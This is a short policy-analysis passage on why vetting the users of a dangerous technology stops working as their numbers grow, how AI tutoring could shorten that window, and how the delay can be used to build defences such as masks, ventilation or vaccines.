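Vetting works only while few people can use a technology and somebody knows who they are. Suppose that 10,000 people can use it at first, that the number doubles every year, and that one person in a million is dangerous. After about seven years, a million people would be able to use it, and we should expect one of them to be dangerous. After about 13 years, there would be 100 million users, 100 of them dangerous, and vetting them all would be a form of mass surveillance. The 99 per cent test would also flag about a million harmless users.

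AI could shorten this period by helping people do work that used to require years of training. Someone who learned the method from a chatbot might never apply for a laboratory job, so no employer would vet him. Controls on materials could remain effective longer than controls on people, because even a skilled attacker may need to buy them. But controls on synthetic DNA help only if the weapon requires it.

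The extra time is most useful if someone uses it to build defences. Five years might be enough to stockpile masks, improve ventilation or develop a vaccine against a particular virus. The delay would help much less if no defence was possible, or if governments assumed that vetting had solved the problem.

Some technologies might never have this early period. In the "easy nukes" scenario, there would be no specialists to vet and no unusual materials to control.
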